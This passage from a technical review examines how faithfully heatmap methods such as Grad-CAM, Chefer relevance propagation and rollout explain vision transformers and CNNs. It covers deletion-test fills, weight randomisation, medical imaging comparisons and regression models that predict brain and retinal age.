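The studies also used different scores. Chefer and colleagues measured overlap with the whole object and the effect of deleting pixels, while the pointing score depends only on the heatmap's highest point. A map that covers most of an object but peaks on one background patch can score well on overlap but fail the pointing test. The benchmark's favourable result also comes partly from networks such as Swin-B, whose final grid is a natural place to read features.

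Even a small change of layer can matter. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared five methods on nine CNNs and two ViTs. For the ViTs, they applied Grad-CAM to the normalised tokens entering the last layer's MLP, just after the attention step instead of just before it. In a standard ViT, the patch tokens have no gradient at that point, so any heatmap's weights must come from the class token's gradient.

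Their results fit this account. For each pet photograph, they selected as many of the heatmap's top pixels as there were pixels within the animal's outline, then measured the fraction that fell inside it. Pixels chosen at random would score about 0.30. Grad-CAM scored 0.31 on ViT-B/16 and 0.32 on the larger ViT-L/16, compared with 0.46 on a pretrained ResNet-50. However, the other four methods scored only 0.34 to 0.35 on ViT-B/16, so the choice of layer may explain only part of Grad-CAM's low score.

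### The fill changes the ranking

A deletion test has to fill the pixels it removes with something. *Back to the Baseline* found that the ranking of the heatmap methods depends on the fill for both a ViT and a ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, the researchers tried 11 fills, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels.

A linear model is enough to show why. If the output is $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and the test replaces pixel $i$ with the value $c$, the output falls by

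$$w_i\,(x_i - c).$$

The heatmap that uses the fill as its baseline therefore does best on the test. Suppose pixel A has a value of 4 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 1 and a weight of 3. With a fill of 0, removing A lowers the output by 4 and removing B lowers it by 3, so a good heatmap ranks A first. With a fill of −2, the drops are 6 and 9, so a good heatmap ranks B first.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for a linear model, gradient times input gives the best order for changing pixels when the fill is zero. It also states that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, but the proof of this second claim has a sign error. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the output falls fastest when pixels are changed in the opposite order. The paper's broader conclusion that the best method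 depends on the fill is still correct.

Insertion tests gave more stable rankings on the ResNet, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were, to the network, very unlike its training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images. On the ViT, the insertion rankings were less stable too. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't remove the dependence on the fill either.

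A realistic fill causes a different problem because it can put back the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the surrounding snow, an image generator filling in the missing background will probably add more snow, and a faithful heatmap will then get a poor score. Plain fills aren't neutral either, since the ResNet confidently assigned a class to most images that contained only the fill.

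*Back to the Baseline* proposes making a fill for each network by optimising an image until the features just before the classifier are close to zero. These fills removed more information than the standard ones while keeping the images closer to the training data. But nobody knows the correct ranking of the heatmap methods, so the experiments can't show that the new fill ranks them more accurately. Until someone can show which fill does, a small lead in a deletion test with a single fill is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

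### Training the network on deletions

Another option is to train the network on images altered in the same way as the test images. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each image into 16 patches and fine-tuned networks on ImageNet with one random patch missing from half of the images. They then removed each patch in turn, recorded the drop in the class score, and correlated the 16 drops with the heatmap's total in each patch, so a perfect ranking would score 1.

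The fine-tuning changed the networks only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy went from 76.1% to 76.9% on complete images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was missing. The probabilities for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But the heatmaps explain the fine-tuned network, so using them to explain the original requires assuming that the two work alike.

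Hesse and colleagues also ran two older tests on the original ResNet-50. One removes more and more of the image, and the other removes single patches without any fine-tuning. Higher is better in every column, but the first column has a different scale from the others:

| Method | Removing more and more | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
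| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Same, absolute values | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Same, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |

Grad-CAM came first in both older tests, but after fine-tuning it scored below integrated gradients with a noise baseline, so part of its earlier lead may have come from how the network reacted to unfamiliar images. It was still close to the top, and the large patches suited its coarse grid. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to separate them well.

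Taking absolute values roughly halved the score of integrated gradients in the fine-tuned test but raised it in the test that removed more and more of the image. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the heatmap after every removal, the signed versions scored higher in that test too. Their explanation is that the heatmap's sign matters for small changes to the image, while its magnitudes matter more once most of the image is gone.

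This is a problem for the 2026 benchmark, because Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of every heatmap before scoring it. That step did not change Grad-CAM's heatmaps, since its ReLU had already removed the negative values, but it removed the signs from integrated gradients and gradient times input. It therefore biased the comparison towards Grad-CAM on the faithfulness measures.

Fine-tuning also made the choice of fill matter much less. The ranking with a zero fill correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for a blurred image. Hesse and colleagues tried only these three fills and fine-tuned the network separately for each, so the result doesn't show that a single network would give the same ranking with any fill.

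Their findings on transformers differ from the benchmark's. Heatmaps scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16, but the methods ranked fairly similarly on all three. On the ViT, the original method of Chefer and colleagues tied for first with integrated gradients using a noise baseline, and rollout ranked in the middle. The benchmark's weak correlations come from a localisation score and a wider range of transformers, so rankings could be similar on a CNN and a standard ViT but differ on EfficientViT.

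The lower scores on the ViT may not be due to attention. Scores also fell steadily as ResNets got deeper, from 18 layers to 152. BagNet-33, a CNN that adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, reached 0.797. In such a network, the effect of removing a patch depends little on the rest of the image. Patches interact in most networks, so this test, like leave-one-out, is weak when patches carry the same evidence.

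On ResNet-50, almost every method did better on the test when its heatmaps explained the raw score rather than the probability. But the test, as Hesse and colleagues define it, measures drops in the raw score, which gives raw-score heatmaps an advantage.

### What weight randomisation can show

Weight randomisation changes the network instead of the image, so it does not require choosing a fill for masked pixels. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes randomising the weights layer by layer and comparing the heatmaps using a rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with those of the original.

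Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its heatmaps would change completely whenever the weights changed. The test also favors noisy methods, since two noisy maps rarely look alike.

Many experiments randomise only part of the network, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and treated the result only as a complementary check. This kind of test leaves the convolutional feature maps unchanged. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by those maps, so some similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation is unavoidable and isn't evidence against the method. Residual connections have a similar effect in a ViT because they carry information past the randomised parts of a layer.

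Papers on transformers often use the randomisation test to support a new method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention weights of a small DeiT from the last layer backwards, and its heatmaps degraded. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own network in the same order and found low similarity between the heatmaps before and after, though the ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation. Both results show that the heatmaps depend on the network's weights, unlike the output of an edge detector, but not whether the highlighted patches affected the prediction.

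*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that heatmaps from a fully randomised ResNet-34 did slightly better in deletion tests than random noise. A CNN's architecture alone apparently makes its heatmaps highlight some informative parts of an image. Deletion studies could therefore use heatmaps from an untrained network as a baseline, which would be harder to beat than noise.

A heatmap that depends more on the network's learned weights doesn't necessarily localise better, either. Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining usually increased this dependence but didn't consistently improve the heatmaps' overlap with the marked regions.

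### Four transformers on medical images

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, which multiplies attention by its gradient before combining the layers. They fine-tuned four transformers to classify blood cells and breast ultrasound images: an ordinary ViT, Swin, DeiT (which learns partly from a CNN "teacher"), and a ViT pretrained without labels using DINO.

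They measured explanation quality by deletion and insertion, using the area under the curve of the class probability. Deletion should be low and insertion high. The tests covered 520 blood-cell images and 117 ultrasound images:

| Images and network | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: rollout | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
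| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Barekatain and Glocker's results contradict their statement that Grad-CAM did better on every network. Grad-CAM did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, rollout did better in five, and one was a tie. In the deletion test, rollout was better for both ViT and Swin on both sets of images.

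They also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four networks to explain. Its Grad-CAM scores were the best on both datasets, although it was less accurate than ViT and Swin. But these scores depend on the network's confidence as well as on the heatmap. A network whose probabilities drop sharply when any part of the image is removed will get a good deletion score even with a mediocre heatmap. The networks also differed in size (ViT was base-sized, DINO small, and DeiT and Swin tiny), so the pretraining method may not explain DINO's better scores.

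The paper describes Grad-CAM as using "a selected transformer layer" without naming it, and doesn't explain how rollout combined Swin's attention maps, which cover only small windows. It also includes no random heatmaps for comparison, so Swin's deletion score of 0.82 on blood cells could mean either that Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong pixels or that Swin's confidence stays high whichever pixels are removed.

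## Transformers that predict a number

All the transformers in those comparisons were classifiers. Researchers also train transformers to predict a quantity, such as a person's age, and some explain the prediction with the method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies relevance by gradients in every attention layer. The method runs on a single numerical output without raising an error, but its values are then less informative than they appear.

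### The Chefer formula with a single output

A regression network has only one output, $\hat y$, so that output gets the starting relevance of 1 and the gradients are those of $\hat y$. The rest of the formula stays the same.

A single attention head with three patches is enough to see the effect. Suppose the class token collects two features, and the network predicts age as $\hat y = 50 + x_1 - x_2$. The patches have the value vectors (6, 0), (0, 8) and (4, 4), and the class token attends to them with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the predicted age is 51. (The example leaves out the residual connection, layer normalisation and the MLP.)

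The last linear layer passes relevance only through positive contributions. Here $x_1$ contributes +4 and $x_2$ contributes −3, so $x_1$ receives all the relevance. Patch A supplied three quarters of $x_1$ and patch C one quarter. After the halving step for matrix products, the attention weights for A and C have relevances of 0.375 and 0.125.

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years added through the value vector | 3 | −2 | 0 |
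| Gradient for the attention weight | 6 | −8 | 0 |
| Chefer map for $\hat y$ | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Chefer map for $-\hat y$ | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |

Patch B lowered the predicted age by two years, but the map for $\hat y$ doesn't show this effect. The 2.25 for patch A isn't in years, because relevance is a share of 1 and depends on the other patches. If patch C's value vector were (44, 4), patch A would still add three years, but its heatmap value would fall to 0.64.

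As with Grad-CAM, subtracting a reference value changes only the constant 50, so the map is the same for "why 51 and not 40?" and "why 51 and not 60?".

### Explaining the negated output

With Grad-CAM, a second map for $-\hat y$ recovers the evidence that lowered the prediction. Negating the output in the Chefer method reverses the sign of every attention gradient and every contribution in the last linear layer. Now $x_2$ contributes +3 and $x_1$ contributes −4, so all the relevance goes to $x_2$.

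The second map does highlight patch B, but its value of 2.67 is higher than patch A's 2.25 in the first map, even though patch A had the larger effect. You can't compare values between the two maps because each map divides up its own relevance of 1.

The simplified version, which multiplies attention by its gradient without relevance propagation, avoids this problem within a layer. It gives 3, −2 and 0 before the ReLU, and negating the output reverses the signs. But combining several layers can remove evidence from both maps.

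For example, suppose patch 1 holds a value of 5. In the first layer, it attends with a weight of 0.5 to patch 2, which has a value of −4, so patch 1 now holds 3. In the second layer, the class token attends to patch 1 with a weight of 0.5, which adds 1.5 years to the prediction. Without patch 2, it would have added 2.5 years, so patch 2 lowered the prediction by a year. Attention times gradient is −1 for the first step and +1.5 for the second. The ReLU removes the first step from the map for $\hat y$ and the second step from the map for $-\hat y$. Patch 2 affects the prediction only through the two steps together, so it gets zero in both maps.

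### Keeping the sign and the unit

Chefer and colleagues start with a more general propagation rule that keeps negative contributions and preserves the total, and later restrict it to positive contributions. In the three-patch example, applying the general rule to the one year by which the prediction exceeds 50 would give the features 4 and −3, and the value vectors of the patches 3, −2 and 0.

In a full transformer, you can get a similar result by holding the attention weights, the standard deviations in layer normalisation and the gates in GELU at their values for the image. The prediction is then a constant plus a linear function of the patch vectors:

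$$\hat y = c + \sum_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_k E_{ik}\,\frac{\tilde\partial \hat y}{\partial E_{ik}}.$$

Here $E_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of patch $i$'s vector before the network adds the position embedding, and $\tilde\partial$ marks a gradient with those quantities held fixed. The constant $c$ collects the biases, the position embeddings and the class token's starting vector. Each $r_i$ is a signed number of years, and negating the output only reverses the signs.

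*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to explain time-series forecasts, starting from the predicted mean. It then averages the absolute values to measure how strongly each variable affects the forecast. An image heatmap for a regression network should be made without that last step.

In the ViT-B ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule located objects better than fixing the attention weights, but it conserved less of the relevance. The softmax rule may be a reasonable choice for a class score, but for an age in years, conserving the total relevance matters more. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) also found that fixing the attention weights conserved relevance much better on a DINOv3 transformer.

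Other choices can still spoil the result. If the last linear layer uses the γ rule, which favours positive weights, the maps for $\hat y$ and $-\hat y$ are no longer negatives of each other, so that layer should use the basic rule. Going from patches to pixels also requires a baseline. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* uses each image's average colour instead of black.

The signed map still has no meaningful reference value, because $c$ isn't an age that anyone chose. Fixing the output bias at 60 years doesn't solve this, since $c$ includes much more than that bias. The restructuring method of Letzgus and colleagues needs a ReLU before the last linear layer, where a standard ViT has layer normalisation. Integrated gradients would work if the path started at an image with a predicted age of 60, because the values would then add up to the difference between the prediction and 60.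 But the values depend on which starting image you choose.

Some evidence suggests that two-directional maps can be faithful, but it comes only from classifiers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* tested BiCAM, which shows evidence for and against a class. The gap between removing the least and the most important patches first was 0.382 on ImageNet, against 0.369 for the best competing method. On photographs with two classes, it was 0.463 against 0.427. Both leads are small, and the test used only one fill for the removed patches.

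### Heatmaps for predicted age

Four studies of brain and retinal age use quite different heatmaps:

- Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, compared a Swin transformer and a simple ViT with a ResNet-50 on 46,381 people's brain scans.
- Kan, Jones and Oishi (2025), in *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, combined slices from three directions with the volumes of 280 brain structures.
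- Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, fine-tuned RETFound, a large ViT for images of the retina, on 71,343 people.
- Kamei, Miyake and colleagues (2025), in *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer on retinal photographs from Japan.

| Study | Average error (years) | Heatmap method | Treatment of direction | Support for the heatmap |
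|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 2.67 (Swin), 3.02 (ViT) | Gradient times input | Colour scale from low to high | Similar across networks; regions known to age |
| Kan and colleagues | 3.65 | Gradient of the squared error | Absolute value | Regions known to age |
| Trofimova and colleagues | 2.85 | Chefer method; attention maps | Chefer formula keeps positive products | Similar across training runs; known anatomy |
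| Kamei and colleagues | 3.00–3.42 | Grad-CAM | Standard Grad-CAM keeps positive values | Inspection of examples |

This support mostly concerns plausibility or consistency, not faithfulness. All four studies also focus on the age gap, the predicted age minus the person's real age. Kamei and colleagues give the example of someone aged about 55 with a predicted retinal age of 59.2. None of these heatmap methods can explain this gap by showing why the network predicted 59 rather than 55.

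Siegel and colleagues were the most cautious, using their heatmaps only as supplementary evidence and calling for validation on brain images before anyone drew major conclusions from such maps. Their Swin transformer was as accurate as the ResNet (an error of 2.66 years), and the two networks' predictions correlated at 0.94. The average heatmaps of all three networks highlighted the cerebellum, basal ganglia and brain stem. But the heatmaps were made with gradient times input, which multiplies every network's gradients by the same scans, so some of the similarity is automatic.

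Kan and colleagues took the gradient of the training loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and the real age. This uses the right reference value, the real age, but the error only multiplies the gradient of the prediction, as in the contrastive version of Grad-CAM. If the prediction is exactly right, the map is blank. In the group average, a person whose predicted age is off by ten years counts ten times as much as an equally sensitive person whose predicted age is off by one year.

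Their choice of slices may also have affected the ranking of brain regions. The network received only a central slab, 60 mm thick, from each direction. Tissue near the middle of the brain lies in all three slabs, and the researchers added the gradients from the three views. The highest-ranked regions included the ventricles, the thalamus and the internal capsule, which are all near the middle. The researchers divided each region's total by its volume, but this doesn't correct for the overlap between slabs.

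In the retinal study by Trofimova and colleagues, the Chefer maps highlighted mainly the macula in the youngest quarter of people, and both the macula and the optic disc in the oldest. The network may use the disc more in older eyes. Alternatively, the disc may lower the predicted age in young eyes but be missing from their maps, because the formula can drop evidence that lowers the output. Covering the disc in both groups and recording the change in predicted age would help distinguish these explanations.

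The attention maps instead highlighted the area around the macula and, especially in older women, the main blood vessels. The researchers suggest that the network may rely more on vessels when it predicts older women's ages, though attention maps alone can't establish this. The network's internal features also correlated with vessel density, but a network can represent something without using it for a prediction.

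Kamei and colleagues specify that they applied Grad-CAM to the normalisation layer of the last block, which is more detail than many papers give, but a Swin block has two such layers. Neither produces the blank map of a standard ViT, because Swin averages its final tokens. Kamei and colleagues report that the network focused on the fovea and the blood vessels. For their 384-pixel images, however, a standard Swin has a final grid of only 12 by 12 cells, which is too coarse to separate most vessels from the tissue between them.

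Researchers can reasonably show only one direction if they say so. *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages* (2022), which didn't use a transformer, notes that direction matters for brain age but analyses only positive relevance because it studies accelerated ageing. Users of the Chefer method may make this choice without realising it.

### Two tests of faithfulness

Kasteleyn and Lucic (*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, 2026) tested relevance propagation on Aurora, a weather model with a 3D Swin transformer. They masked the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic during the Great Storm of 1987. The squared change in the pressure forecast for Europe was 3.31 times as large as when they masked random pixels, so the typical change was about 1.8 times as large.

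This is evidence that the heatmap highlighted influential pixels, but it comes from one storm. The relevant pixels were also clustered around the storm, while random pixels are scattered, and masking scattered pixels may affect a network's prediction less. Masking an equally compact patch elsewhere would be a fairer comparison.

Kasteleyn and Lucic also started the propagation from the network's internal activations over Europe, so the heatmap in effect explains the sum of those activations rather than the pressure forecast. The sign of an internal feature is arbitrary. If you reversed it and the weights applied to it, the forecast would stay the same but the heatmap would change. Starting from the predicted pressure at one place would avoid this problem and give the relevance a unit.

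Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a ViT that predicts age from faces. Their explanations were small sets of concepts (directions in the network's last representation), not heatmaps. They added up the weighted concepts and compared the total with the network's prediction. With five concepts, the average difference was 3.67 years for a sparse autoencoder and 32.6 years for another method, CDISCO. A heatmap whose values must sum to the network's output would pass this test automatically, even if it assigned the years to the wrong parts of the image.

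### Running the brain-scan test on a transformer

A stricter test would use the corrected brain measurements of Siegel and colleagues, which tie each target to one region. The results wouldn't depend on a fill colour, as deletion scores do. The 3D Swin and simple ViT from the brain-age comparison would suit this test because they already run on scans from the same source.

The researchers would first have to repeat the masking check, training each transformer on scans with and without the target region. They should also check what the trained network uses outside that region. Attention easily connects distant parts of a scan, so a transformer might use overall brain size to correct a local measurement. Because the scans are aligned, the researchers could paste the target region from one person's scan into another's and see whether the prediction also depends on the surrounding tissue. Visible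 seams could affect the prediction, so pasting between similar brains would be safer.

The comparison would include Grad-CAM at a stated layer, both Chefer versions, the signed rule, gradient times input and SmoothGrad. The original scores used absolute values, but a regression test should also check direction and unit. If a network uses only the target region, that region's total in a faithful signed map should rise by one unit whenever the prediction does. SmoothGrad would need a separate standard because it measures sensitivity.

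Patch size also matters. With 16 mm patches, a scan of 160 by 192 by 160 mm gives 1,200 tokens, and neighbouring structures may share a patch. Shifting the scans by half a patch would show whether the patch grid caused a miss.

The main obstacle is computing time. Training two transformers on each of ten targets, using scans with and without the region, would require 40 networks, and Siegel and colleagues needed several days to train each brain-age transformer. A smaller study could start with the pallidum and the putamen, neighbouring structures for which Grad-CAM gave very different results on the CNN.
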